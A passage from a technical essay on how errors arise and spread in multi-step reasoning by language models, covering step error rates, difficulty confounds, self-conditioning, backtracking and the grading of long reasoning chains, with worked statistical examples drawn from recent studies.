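| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 95% | 14 | 4 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

Going from 99 to 99.9 percent looks like a small improvement on a one-step test, but it makes the model's reach ten times longer.

The formula p^n assumes that the risk of error is the same at every step, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats it as only a baseline, because models sometimes recover and errors can depend on each other. A model that gets 90 percent of all steps right completes 35 percent of ten-step problems if its errors are independent, but 90 percent if they all fall in the same tenth of the problems.

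Sinha and colleagues' experiments contradict the assumption of constant risk. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, then one word per turn, and asked for the running total without any written reasoning. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs lasted 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99 percent, half would have lasted 69. Earlier mistakes in the conversation made new ones more likely, but they were not the only cause of the decline. When the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with correct ones, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level.

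### Dividing by the chains still intact

A histogram of first-error positions shows more errors at early steps even when the risk is constant. With a 5 percent chance of error at every step, 5 percent of all chains first fail at step 1, but only 1.9 percent first fail at step 20, because only 38 percent are still correct when they get there. In a 100-step problem, 79 percent of the first errors would fall in the first 30 steps.

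The step error rate allows for this:

step error rate at step t = first errors at step t ÷ chains still correct when step t begins

Chains that end without an error need some care. The table follows 200 imaginary chains of two to four steps.

| Step | Chains still correct at the start | First errors | Chains that end here without an error | Step error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 | 0 | 10% |
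| 2 | 180 | 18 | 62 | 10% |
| 3 | 100 | 15 | 35 | 15% |
| 4 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% |

The number of first errors halves between step 1 and step 4, while the risk doubles. A chain that ends correctly after two steps counts in the second column at steps 1 and 2 and then leaves the table. Statisticians call such a chain censored. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same method to agents' choices, treating an agent that never makes a particular choice in a 20-step episode as censored at step 20.

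Two shortcuts give badly wrong rates. Leaving out the 137 chains that never had an error makes the rate appear to climb from 32 percent at step 1 to 100 percent at step 4, because every remaining chain contains an error. If the denominator includes chains that have already finished, the rate at step 4 appears to be 7 percent (10 out of 147), and the risk seems to fall.

Given the step error rates, the chance of completing a four-step problem without an error is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8, or 55 percent. The share of all chains without an error is higher, at 69 percent, because many were short.

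This calculation assumes that chains that leave early would have faced the same later risks as those that stay. That's doubtful if short problems are easier, and also for responses that hit a length limit. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) separately estimates how fast unfinished responses reach right and wrong answers as the token budget grows. For several model configurations, wrong answers eventually arrive faster than right ones. A response that is still running at the limit may therefore be more likely to go wrong than an average one, even if it contains no error yet.

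In a supplied run, the grader restores the correct results before every step, so the denominator doesn't shrink as the chain goes on. This allowed Gu and colleagues to compare *Omanic*'s last hop with the earlier ones.

### A rising rate in a long task

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, calculated these rates for a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step, Qwen3-8B received a record with a short code and had to report whether the code had appeared before. Over 20 runs, 7 first errors of this kind came before step 200 and 12 came after. The runs that were still correct covered 3,713 steps in the first half and only 1,063 in the second, so the error rate per step rose sixfold, from 0.19 to 1.1 percent, although the number of errors less than doubled.

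These runs could already contain other kinds of error, such as a wrong sum. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, the rate still rose, from 3 in 2,682 to 5 in 385, though this comparison rests on only eight errors.

The higher error rate late in the task doesn't mean that the model got worse at doing the same thing, because the later steps were also harder. Some codes came back after 5 or 40 steps and others after 150 or 300, and the longest gaps can only occur late in a run. At the two short gaps, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it, with no sign of a decline. It did much worse at the long gaps. It also reported new codes as repeats more often, once in 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 after it, perhaps because it had more codes to confuse.

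### A falling rate that no problem has

The opposite pattern can appear when a benchmark mixes easy and hard problems. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of error at each step of 500 easy problems and a 20 percent chance at each step of 500 hard ones.

| Step | Easy problems still correct | Hard problems still correct | Step error rate for all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 11% |
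| 10 | 417 | 67 | 4.5% |
| 20 | 341 | 7 | 2.4% |

The combined rate falls by more than three-quarters, although the risk is constant in every problem. The hard problems simply drop out first.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, applies this point to a debate about how AI agents fail. The evaluation group METR plots an agent's success rate against the time people need for each task. Toby Ord first argued that the curve fits a constant risk of failure per minute of human work, but later concluded from new analyses that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao proves that the curves behind this later conclusion are also consistent with a constant or even rising risk within every task, if tasks differ enough in difficulty.

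Repeated attempts can help separate these explanations. If the risk stays constant from step to step within each problem, two ten-step attempts carry the same total risk as one twenty-step attempt. In the example above, the model completes 34 percent of twenty-step problems, so it should also complete 34 percent of ten-step problems twice in a row. A lower figure would suggest that the risk falls as a problem goes on, and a higher figure would suggest that it rises.

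This comparison assumes that the first ten steps of a twenty-step problem are as hard as a ten-step problem. Zhao tested that assumption in four experiments with two open-weight reasoning models, giving them the same problems at two lengths. In all four, doubling the number of steps lowered average accuracy on the steps both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt seem to account for much of the drop. A benchmark that grades every step can avoid the problem by calculating step error rates separately for each length, ideally from many attempts at the same problems.

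### Reports that errors come early

Several studies report that reasoning tends to go wrong near the beginning. None of them calculates a step error rate, although two publish enough data to work out part of one.

*OpenDiscoveryTrace* (Bansal and Balaji, 2026) recorded three leading models working on 124 scientific tasks with tools such as a Python interpreter. Of the 372 runs, 116 contained an error, and in 68.1 percent of those the first error came at the first step. A program that always guesses the first step would be right that often, so an error-finder has to do better to show any skill on this dataset.

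Of the 372 runs in Bansal and Balaji's study, 79 went wrong at the first step, an error rate of 21 percent, and 37 went wrong later. At least half of the runs lasted no more than two steps, so many had little opportunity to fail late. The first step may well have been the riskiest, but readers can't tell by how much because Bansal and Balaji don't report how many runs were still intact at each later step.

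Bansal and Balaji acknowledge that the test setup also contributes to the pattern, because the first real action is usually a tool call and many of the errors are failed calls. These errors often had little effect on the outcome. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.5 errors per run and GPT-5.4 only 0.08, yet a judge rated 84 percent of Claude's runs and 89 percent of GPT's successful. This weakens Bansal and Balaji's suggestion that monitoring the first tool calls could prevent most failures.

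Errors are even more concentrated in mathematics. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's attempts at competition problems. They split each response at blank lines and had Gemini 3 Pro label the pieces, with human checks. More than 85 percent of the errors began in the first 30 percent of the response. They counted every change from a valid piece to an invalid one, so a response that recovered and failed again contributes more than one error.

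Zhu and colleagues didn't divide the number of first errors at each step by the number of chains still free of errors, so a constant risk of error per step could produce much the same result. With a 6 percent chance of error at each of 100 steps, about 85 percent of first errors would fall in the first 30 steps.

### What normalised position leaves out

Zhu and colleagues give the place of an error as a fraction of the response, which is its normalised position:

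normalised position = step of the error ÷ number of steps in the chain

Dividing the step number of the first error by the length of the chain puts chains of different lengths on one scale, but it doesn't show how many steps the model got right before the error. An error at step 3 of 10 and one at step 30 of 100 both have a position of 0.3, although the first came after two correct steps and the second after 29.

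Giving the position of a first error as a fraction of the chain's length makes the risk hard to calculate, because a tenth of a ten-step chain is one step and a tenth of a 100-step chain is ten. If the chance of error is a constant 5 percent per step, a chain with no earlier errors has a 5 percent chance of failing within a given tenth if it has ten steps and a 40 percent chance if it has 100.

The length of a chain can also depend on the error. If a model goes wrong at step 10 and stops at step 20, the error is 0.5 of the way through the chain, but if the model continues to step 50, the same error is at 0.2. Zhu and colleagues found that wrong responses were much longer than right ones and that most of the extra length came after the error. Some of the early concentration of errors they report is therefore probably due to the extra steps after the error.

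These problems don't rule out a real, high risk of error at the start, since choosing the wrong approach can easily ruin a solution. A researcher could test for this by numbering the pieces from the beginning and counting how many responses were still valid at each one.

### The cost of a bad start

Early errors can be harmful without being common. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured only how much early errors harm the final answer, so they had no reason to count how many chains were still free of errors at later steps. They collected 64 responses to each of 60 competition questions from two reasoning models. They cut each response off just before its first "Alternatively", a word that often introduces a new approach, and made the model answer from what it had written so far. They left out questions that a model always or never solved.

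When this early answer was wrong, a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's complete responses were right about 40 percentage points less often. The gap was 43 points on the hardest third of the difficulty scale and 33 on the easiest third, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain all of it.

A wrong early answer doesn't always mean that the first section contains a mistake, because the model may have reasoned correctly but not finished. Liao and colleagues also didn't repeat the test with errors in later sections, so the 40-point drop doesn't show that an error at the start does more harm than one in the middle. Their evidence that the first section matters most is that its wording is the most similar to the conclusion's, which doesn't show that the section influenced the conclusion.

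### Working out the rates for SciRigor

The fullest figures come from *SCIRIGOR* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 data analyses from published scientific articles. An agent receives a question and the data and must produce a program, numerical results, a figure and a list of findings. The grader checks whether the data support the findings and, if not, identifies the earliest stage where that support fails.

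In ten complete runs of the benchmark, 936 of the 1,000 analyses failed. Of these, 48.2 percent first went wrong when the agent selected or transformed the data, and only 9.8 percent first went wrong after the results stage. Liu, Nie and colleagues report these as shares of all failures and do not adjust for how many analyses were still correct at each stage. The adjustment is easy to make because the total number of analyses is known.

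| Stage | Still intact | First failures | Share of first failures | Failure rate at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the program and producing the required files | 1,000 | 282 | 30.1% | 28% |
| Selecting and transforming data | 718 | 451 | 48.2% | 63% |
| Computing results | 267 | 111 | 11.9% | 42% |
| Figure, findings and record of sources | 156 | 92 | 9.8% | 59% |

Handling the data is still the biggest obstacle, but the last group is almost as bad. It has few first failures mainly because few analyses got that far. (It also combines three stages. If all three were equally risky, each would have a failure rate of about 26 percent.)

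Of the 64 analyses that succeeded completely, 58 came from four configurations of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. The rates for later steps therefore mostly describe strong systems, and weaker ones might have done worse if they had reached those steps.

### Does a model fail at the same kind of step each time?

Positions pooled over many problems don't show whether a model fails in the same way whenever it attempts a particular problem. Lin and Huang (2026), in *Where Larger Models Excel*, propose an Error Dispersion Index for this. They assign the first error in each failed response to one of five stages: reading the problem, understanding it, turning it into a mathematical or logical operation, carrying out the steps, and expressing the answer. For each question, they then calculate the entropy of the stages, a measure of how spread out they are:

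H = −Σ P_i log₂ P_i

Here P_i is the share of first errors at stage i, and H leaves out stages with none. The index is H divided by its largest possible value for that number of failures. It is 0 if every failure begins at the same stage and 1 if the failures are spread as evenly as possible across stages. If eight of ten failures begin when the model carries out the steps and two when it sets up the operation, H is 0.72, the maximum is 2.32 and the index is 0.31.

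Lin and Huang calculated the index for Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming. The averages ranged from 0.05 to 0.27, and Lin and Huang conclude that the failures reflect missing abilities rather than chance. The stages are too broad for the index to establish that. A model that makes a random slip in a different calculation each time would have all its first errors in the fourth stage, and its index would be 0.

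Lin and Huang set a generous threshold by treating an average index below 0.4 as evidence of consistent failure. If each of ten failures were equally likely to fall into either of two stages, the expected index would be about 0.40. If one of the stages had an 80 percent chance, the expected index would be about 0.28, close to the 0.27 for GPT-OSS-20B in mathematics. The lowest averages suggest more consistency than an 80 percent chance would produce, but Gemini 3 Pro assigned the stages, and a bias toward one label would also lower the index.

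The choice of questions also limits the result. Lin and Huang kept only questions that a larger model from the same family answered correctly at least 60 percentage points more often than the smaller model over ten attempts. The smaller model usually fails these questions, so one would expect to find a recurring weakness there. A stricter test would use fixed procedures, where a grader can check whether repeated attempts fail at the same numbered step with the same wrong value.

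## What happens after the first error

In the arithmetic example, runs A and B both first go wrong at S5, where they have 3 instead of 2, but run A gets 14 and run B gets the correct answer, 8. To explain the difference, a grader has to follow the wrong value through the steps that depend on it.

Dziri and co-authors published an early way of doing this in *Faith and Fate* (2023), which tested models on long multiplication, logic puzzles and a dynamic programming problem. They treated a solution as a graph that links each step to the steps supplying its inputs, and they sorted the steps into four groups:

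- A fully correct step has the right value, and so does every step it depends on.
- A local error is a new mistake made with correct inputs.
- A propagated error comes from a correct operation on a wrong input.
- A restored value is right even though the model computed it from something wrong.

| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| S3 and S4 | Fully correct | Fully correct |
| S5 | Local error (4 ÷ 2 = 3) | Local error (4 ÷ 2 = 3) |
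| S6 | Propagated error (3 × 6 = 18) | Restored value (3 × 4 = 12) |
| S7 | Propagated error (18 − 4 = 14) | Unclear (12 − 4 = 8) |

S7 in run B is hard to label. Its inputs, operation and value are all right, so none of the three error labels fits, but it isn't fully correct because it depends on S5 via S6.

The scheme also has no group for steps that have both a wrong input and a new mistake. Suppose the model in run A had written 3 × 6 = 20 at S6. The wrong 3 would explain an answer of 18, but not 20, so the model would have made a second mistake.

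Such cases matter because an error can lead to more wrong steps in two ways. Later steps can reason correctly from the wrong value, and the error can also make new mistakes more likely. A grader who labels every wrong step after S5 a propagated error will confuse the two.

### Correct steps that pass on a wrong value

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ask models to put a list into a target order by swapping neighbouring items. One example starts from 3, 1, 4, 2, 5.

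| Step | Items to swap | Model writes | Correct list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First and second | 1, 3, 4, 2, 5 | 1, 3, 4, 2, 5 |
| 2 | Second and third | 1, 4, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 4, 3, 2, 5 |
| 3 | Third and fourth | 1, 4, 3, 2, 5 | 1, 4, 2, 3, 5 |

The model's only mistake is at step 2. At step 3, it correctly swaps the third and fourth items of the list it had written. Applying the same swap to two different lists always gives two different lists, so every later list would also be wrong, even if the model made every remaining swap correctly.

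In ordinary text, the grader first has to work out which steps depend on which. In an example from *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), one step gives the launch year of the Hubble Space Telescope as 1992 instead of 1990. A later step subtracts that year from 2025, so its result is wrong too. To find such links, Chen and colleagues ask a language model to name the premises of each step. An earlier study of this method found that it recovered 90 percent of the premises. If it missed one link in ten at random, it would follow an error through a chain of five links only 59 percent of the time.

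Models seem to pass on wrong results often in long data analyses. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests models in sessions of about 33 requests, where later requests rely on filters, definitions and results from earlier ones. It records a "cascade error" when a model handles the current request correctly but starts from a wrong earlier result. Cascade errors were the largest of three categories of long-session error, which together made up between 52 percent (GPT-5.4) and 69 percent (Kimi K2.6) of failures. The other two were forgetting earlier information and using the wrong version of a result.

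To test whether deleting stored results keeps errors from carrying forward, Xu and colleagues cleared the code environment once during each task, which erased the variables but kept the conversation. For tasks where the model had scored below 70 percent on the remaining requests without the reset, accuracy on those requests rose slightly. For the other tasks, it fell substantially. They conclude that a reset helps when the stored results are bad and hurts when they are good.

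That is plausible, but the grouping would produce some of this pattern even if a reset had no effect. Tasks that happened to go badly without the reset would tend to do better in the run with the reset, and tasks that had gone well would tend to do worse. Grouping the tasks by their accuracy before the reset would largely avoid this problem.

### Are new mistakes more likely after an error?

Guo and colleagues found an error rate of 3.1 percent immediately after a correct step (95 percent confidence interval 2.8 to 3.4) and 8.9 percent immediately after a wrong one (8.2 to 9.6), a ratio of 2.87.

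The paper doesn't specify whether a step has to match the true list or only follow from the model's previous list. The second seems more likely, at least for the swap puzzles, because only 8.9 percent of steps after an error were marked wrong. A comparison with the true list would have marked nearly all of them wrong.

If so, the 8.9 percent consists of new mistakes, which do much less damage than the original wrong value. More than 90 percent of the steps after an error are locally valid, but nearly all of them still produce the wrong list. Even if earlier errors caused the whole increase, 100 errors would lead to only about six more, assuming each error affects just the next step.

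This increase also does not affect how often a model completes a chain without errors, which depends only on the step error rates.

The ratio doesn't show that one error causes the next, because hard problems produce runs of errors anyway. Suppose no mistake affects the next, and a model takes 8,000 steps on easy problems, with a 1 percent chance of error at each, and 2,000 on hard problems, with a 12 percent chance. It would make about 80 errors on the easy problems and 240 on the hard ones, where the next step is also more likely to be wrong. Its overall error rate would be 3 percent after a correct step and about 9 percent after a wrong one, almost the same as the published figures.

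A risk of error that rises along the chain could have a similar effect, but probably a much smaller one. The curve that Guo and colleagues fitted for GPT-4o rises from a risk of about 2 percent at the first step to 5 percent at the thirtieth. If mistakes were independent, this increase would give a ratio of only about 1.06.

### Putting errors into the history

Researchers can rule out problem difficulty as the cause of later errors by inserting the first errors themselves. Sinha and colleagues did this with their running-total task, in which the model adds one number per turn. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

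A turn counts as correct if the model updates the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so any drop in accuracy should come from new mistakes.

When models answered without writing out their reasoning, their accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones after a long history of correct answers, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect. But even these three became less accurate when the history contained errors.

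A suggested explanation for further errors is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far. This lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, but it may also lead the model to imitate careless answers earlier in the text.

A history with many inserted errors is a severe test. A model that updates 97 percent of totals correctly would make only about three mistakes in 100 turns, so results at low error rates are more relevant to ordinary use. Inserted mistakes may also differ from the model's own.

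The accuracy of the Qwen3 reasoning models in thinking mode stayed about the same at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. The accuracy of ordinary models still fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even when they were asked to write out their steps.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the right answer rather than continue the pattern. The Qwen3 chat format also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may reduce the influence of those turns. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer to their earlier answers.

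Two attempts to protect models without this training had mixed results. When Sinha and colleagues told the Gemma 3 models to recheck the total at every turn, accuracy improved at first. But the checking used up the available context sooner, and accuracy then fell more sharply. Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns worked better. This removed old errors but also shortened the history, so it's unclear which change helped. The method is better suited to a running total, where the model needs only the last answer, than to a task that requires older results.

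To look for the same effect in realistic tasks, the researchers read annotated failures from three benchmarks for AI agents. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in 20 percent of failures on GAIA, 33 percent on WebShop and 48 percent on ALFWorld. This evidence is much weaker than the experiment, because an agent that repeats a failed search may be imitating its earlier behaviour or may have no better method.

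### Changing one step of a correct chain

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested recovery from a disturbance inside a single chain. They used nine open-weight reasoning models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and only problems that all nine had solved: 600 in mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic.

The researchers cut each model's correct chain after about 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of its length. They altered the text before the cut and had the same model continue from there eight times. Three of the seven alterations were meant to mislead the model: a wrong reasoning step, a false mathematical fact and the opening of a chain about an unrelated topic. Two others added noise, such as random characters. The last two, a paraphrase of the whole chain and a step written by another model, were meant to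 be harmless.

A problem passed if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. By this standard, the models recovered almost perfectly in most settings. Larger models generally did better, and early alterations tended to do more harm than late ones.

However, recovering from noise or misleading text made some chains more than three times as long as the originals. A user who sees only the final answer would notice the disturbance only as a longer wait and a higher bill.

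von Recum and colleagues found that expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", play a central part in recovery. Noise and misleading text prompted more of them. Paraphrasing removed many of these expressions and lowered accuracy, even though it was supposed to leave the content unchanged.

Models may recover less often from their own mistakes than from inserted ones, for two reasons. All nine models could solve the test problems. The inserted errors also came from outside the model, whereas a model's own error may have a lasting cause, such as a formula it hasn't learned correctly. Rereading the step won't help if the model produces the same wrong formula again.

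Some of the inserted errors may not have been errors. In one example, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a result 12 less than nine times the number. In the supposedly wrong step, the result equals 500 plus the original number. This is correct and leads directly to the answer, 64 (564 = 9 × 64 − 12). If many of the other "wrong" steps were also right, the recovery rate for this alteration is too high.

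The pass mark depends only on final answers, so it doesn't show whether a model corrected a false step, ignored it or started over.

### Comparing problems with and without earlier errors

Inserting errors takes extra runs, so some researchers instead sort existing results by whether the earlier answers were right. In *H2R*, Tu, Li and Wen (2026) use HiMath, a set of 151 mathematics problems. Each has three linked sub-questions, and the last usually asks for a proof. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated solutions to the first two and recorded how often it solved the third.

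| Earlier solutions | Final sub-question solved |
|---|---|
| Both right | 57.1% |
| Only the second wrong | 38.1% |
| Only the first wrong | 33.3% |
| Both wrong | 23.8% |

Tu and colleagues conclude that earlier errors spread to the final answer and that errors in the first sub-question are more damaging than errors in the second. They don't report the group sizes, but all four percentages fit groups of 21 problems, with 12, 8, 7 and 5 solved. If the groups were that size, the difference between the first and second sub-questions is a single problem.

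Another result in the same study, however, suggests that the second sub-question is at least as important as the first. Giving eight models a correct solution to only the first sub-question raised their accuracy on the last by an average of 5.5 points, compared with 8.0 points when they received a solution to only the second.

It is also unclear whose errors the table describes. Tu and colleagues call the earlier solutions self-generated in this analysis, but elsewhere they say a stronger model wrote them. If a stronger model did write them, the results show how the tested model works from that model's mistakes rather than its own.

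Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StateGuard*, use a single number, the Dependency Contamination Rate (DCR):

DCR = error rate with at least one wrong earlier result − error rate with no wrong earlier result

Here, an "earlier result" is one that the current step directly depends on. The StateGuard system tracks which results in a data analysis are still valid and prompts the model to repair those that aren't. On LongDS-Bench, it lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's DCR from 62.6 to 56.7 points and raised its accuracy from 44.5 to 54.1 percent.

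A low DCR doesn't necessarily mean that a model handles earlier errors well, because a model that often fails with correct inputs has little accuracy to lose. Qwen3-32B had a DCR of only 34.4 points, but it answered 5 percent of the requests correctly.

For example, suppose a strong model's error rate rises from 10 to 70 percent when an earlier result is wrong, and a weak model's rises from 70 to 100 percent. The strong model has a DCR of 60 points and the weak one only 30, although the weak model fails every time an earlier result is wrong. Liao and colleagues accept that the measure is most useful for capable models. A very weak model may have no steps where all earlier results are correct, in which case its DCR is undefined.

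Dividing the DCR by the success rate with correct earlier results would make models easier to compare. The strong model loses two-thirds of its successes (60 of 90 points), and the weak model loses all of its successes.

### How difficulty inflates both measures

Both measures compare problems where the earlier answers were right with problems where they were wrong. The second group usually contains more hard problems. The next table shows how much this can matter for an imaginary model whose three answers to each problem are independent. The model gets each answer right 90 percent of the time on 100 easy problems and 30 percent of the time on 100 hard ones.

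| Earlier answers | Easy problems | Hard problems | Final answer right, easy | Final answer right, hard | Final answer right, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 9 | 90% | 30% | 84% |
| One wrong | 18 | 42 | 90% | 30% | 48% |
| Both wrong | 1 | 49 | 90% | 30% | 31% |

An earlier error has no effect on the final answer here, yet overall accuracy falls from 84 to 31 percent. The DCR is also far from zero, at 44 points. The error rate is 60 percent when at least one of the two earlier answers is wrong and 16 percent when neither is.

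Steps in real data analysis often need earlier results, so the true effect there is unlikely to be zero. But a DCR of 50 or 60 points could greatly overstate it. A system that changes how often a model succeeds on easy and hard requests could also change the DCR without making the model better at handling earlier errors.

HiMath shows signs of the same bias. Given correct solutions to the first two sub-questions of every problem, the untrained version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved only about 30 percent of the final sub-questions. If the 57.1 percent in the table comes from the same version, correct earlier solutions can't fully explain it, and the problems in that group must also have been easier than average.

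Running the model many times on each problem and comparing attempts at the same problem can reduce the bias. If the model solves the final part in 60 percent of attempts where its earlier answer was correct and 40 percent where it was wrong, problem difficulty can't explain the gap. Other factors still may. For example, if the model misreads the question in some attempts, the misreading could make both answers wrong without the first error causing the second.

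Giving the model the same problem twice also avoids this. One prompt contains a wrong earlier answer, preferably one the model produced in another attempt, and the other contains the correct answer in the same words and layout. The difference in accuracy then comes from the answer alone. Tu and colleagues did something close to this when they replaced the generated solutions with correct ones on the same problems, and accuracy rose for all eight models. *Omanic*'s 4.7-point gap comes from a similar comparison, but it averages over all questions, including those on which the model made no earlier mistake.

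The paired prompts can also separate the two kinds of harm if the grader applies the own-values test to every later step. If more steps fail the test after the wrong answer than after the correct one, the error has caused new mistakes.

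## Backtracking, unused steps and steps the model does not write

Tracing an error through later steps is simple if the model never abandons earlier steps. But reasoning models often detect a problem with an approach and start again, leaving the failed attempt in the text. The first wrong step may then be in that attempt and have nothing to do with the wrong answer.

In this imaginary run C, a model works through the same five-step procedure as in runs A and B. The correct answer is 8.

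| Line | What the model writes | Correct? | Does the final answer depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S3 = 4 + 2 = 6 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | S4 = 6 − 2 = 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | S5 = 4 ÷ 2 = 3 | New mistake | No |
| 4 | S6 = 3 × 6 = 18 | Propagated error | No |
| 5 | Wait, 4 ÷ 2 is 2, so S5 = 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | S6 = 2 × 6 = 14 | New mistake | Yes |
| 7 | S7 = 14 − 4 = 10 | Propagated error | Yes |

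The model corrected its division error in line 3, and the multiplication error in line 6 caused the wrong answer. A grader who stops at the first wrong value would still blame the division. In a fixed procedure, the grader can avoid this by using the last value the model gives for each variable, which also raises the correct prefix from 40 to 60 percent. Most problems have no named variables, so the grader has to work out which attempt led to the answer.

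### Most errors in long chains lead nowhere

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures how often wrong steps feed into the final answer. Three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b) and two ordinary ones (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3) each answered 30 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 24 debate questions, for a total of 1,260 responses.

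Gemini models split each response into steps, mostly single sentences, and linked each step to the earlier ones it drew on. There are 14 kinds of link, such as following from an earlier step, carrying out a plan or contradicting an earlier claim. For the mathematics and science questions, another Gemini model then judged whether each reasoning step was correct, given the earlier steps it was linked to. Lee and colleagues could then follow the links from each wrong step to see whether they led to the final answer. The table gives the results for the three reasoning models.

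| Where the wrong step leads | Share of wrong steps |
|---|---|
| It does not connect to the final answer | 79.6% |
| To a wrong final answer | 14.4% |
| To a correct final answer | 6.0% |

These are shares of all wrong steps, including those in responses that ended correctly. They don't measure the chance that the first error in a failed response caused the failure. That chance is probably higher. A long dead end can also contain many wrong steps, each counted separately.

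Missing links could inflate the 79.6 percent, because one missing link can cut a wrong step off from the answer. The automatic links matched human annotations only moderately well, with an F1 of 0.65. Agreement was 0.87 when people checked 30 responses by editing the automatic links, but reviewers who start from a model's links may overlook the links that the model missed.

Many of the unused errors come from attempts the model gave up. Reasoning models also often correct themselves within a few sentences. In one response, a model gives the mass of an ethoxy group as 31, then writes "Wait" and corrects it to 45. Each response contained about 19 such local checks, compared with 6 checks of the final answer.

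However, the steps that models retract are often correct. When models explicitly corrected an earlier step, 64 percent of the original steps were right, compared with 84 percent of the replacements. Expressions of doubt are also only a rough guide to errors. In mathematics and science, 46 percent of the steps that reasoning models commented on negatively were correct, compared with 78 percent of those they approved of.

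A solver may make a false statement deliberately because the proof needs it. For example, to prove that there is no largest whole number, a solver can assume that there is one, call it N, and point out that N + 1 is larger. Lee and colleagues found 161 such proofs by contradiction and 2,514 places where a model worked through alternative cases in turn. A grader should judge the steps within a case by whether they follow from its assumption, not by whether they are true.

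### Graders that blame the wrong branch

In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they tried to classify a model's mistakes. They trained a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on physics problems whose answers are Python functions, and wanted to know which kinds of mistakes the training removed.

At first, they gave a strong language model the whole reasoning chain and the reference solution and asked it to find the errors. This failed on chains longer than 10,000 tokens, which were common in their data. The model often placed the error in a branch that the solver had abandoned instead of in the derivation behind the answer, though they don't report how often. Judging the chain line by line didn't work either, because a single line often lacked the context needed to judge it and one logical step could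 run over several lines.

Long chains were already difficult for judges when *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench. It has 1,236 responses from three early reasoning models, averaging about 4,400 tokens each, on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. Annotators with graduate training divided their labels by section, with an average of 16 sections per response. DeltaBench marks every section that contains an error, whereas ProcessBench marks only the first error. The annotators also recorded whether each section helped the model towards the answer, and judged that 27 percent of the reasoning did not.

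The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, scored 40.8 out of 100 on F1. On average, it found 57 percent of the wrong sections in a response, but only 37 percent of the sections it flagged were wrong. Judges did worse on longer chains, though harder problems may account for some of that decline. Process reward models, which scored the sections one after another, varied less with chain length but were less accurate overall, with a best score of 29.2. All these judges are now old, and current ones would probably score much higher.

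### Deleting the abandoned attempts

Woodward and colleagues avoided the problem by shortening the chain before judging it. They had gpt-oss-120b delete repeated derivations, abandoned approaches and expressions of self-doubt, then mark where each remaining step began and ended. This reduced a 10,000-token chain to between 5 and 15 steps. They did not allow the model to rewrite anything, because a model that summarizes an argument can silently correct the mistake the researchers are looking for.

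The same model then compared the remaining steps with the reference solution, allowing for a different order or route. It listed every error and chose the type most responsible for the wrong answer, rather than the type of the first error. It also compared the solver's code with the reference code. In one response, the solver correctly derived a coefficient of 1/4 but miscopied it as 1/3 in the code.

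Deleting abandoned approaches is the weak point, because the analyser has to recognize them first, which is close to the task it had failed at before. If it removes a passage that the answer relied on, any error in it disappears too. Woodward and colleagues repeated the analysis with another system and found a similar overall mix of error types, but this doesn't show that the right passages were kept in each response.

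### Following the path back from the answer

Another approach is to keep all the text and record what each step depends on. The grader can then trace the dependencies back from the final answer and look for the first error on that path. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for three kinds of problem. ZebraLogic has logic puzzles about who lives in which house. In the 24 Game, the solver combines four numbers to make 24. In PlanBench, the solver must find a sequence of actions, such as moves that stack blocks in a given order.

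ARBOR turns a response into a tree of intermediate results and finds the failures in three stages:

1. The parser, a Qwen3.8-27B model, assigns each step one of seven operations: derive a result, make an assumption, check a result, close a branch, commit to an answer, restate something or add nothing of substance. It also puts the content into a standard form, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" count as the same fact.
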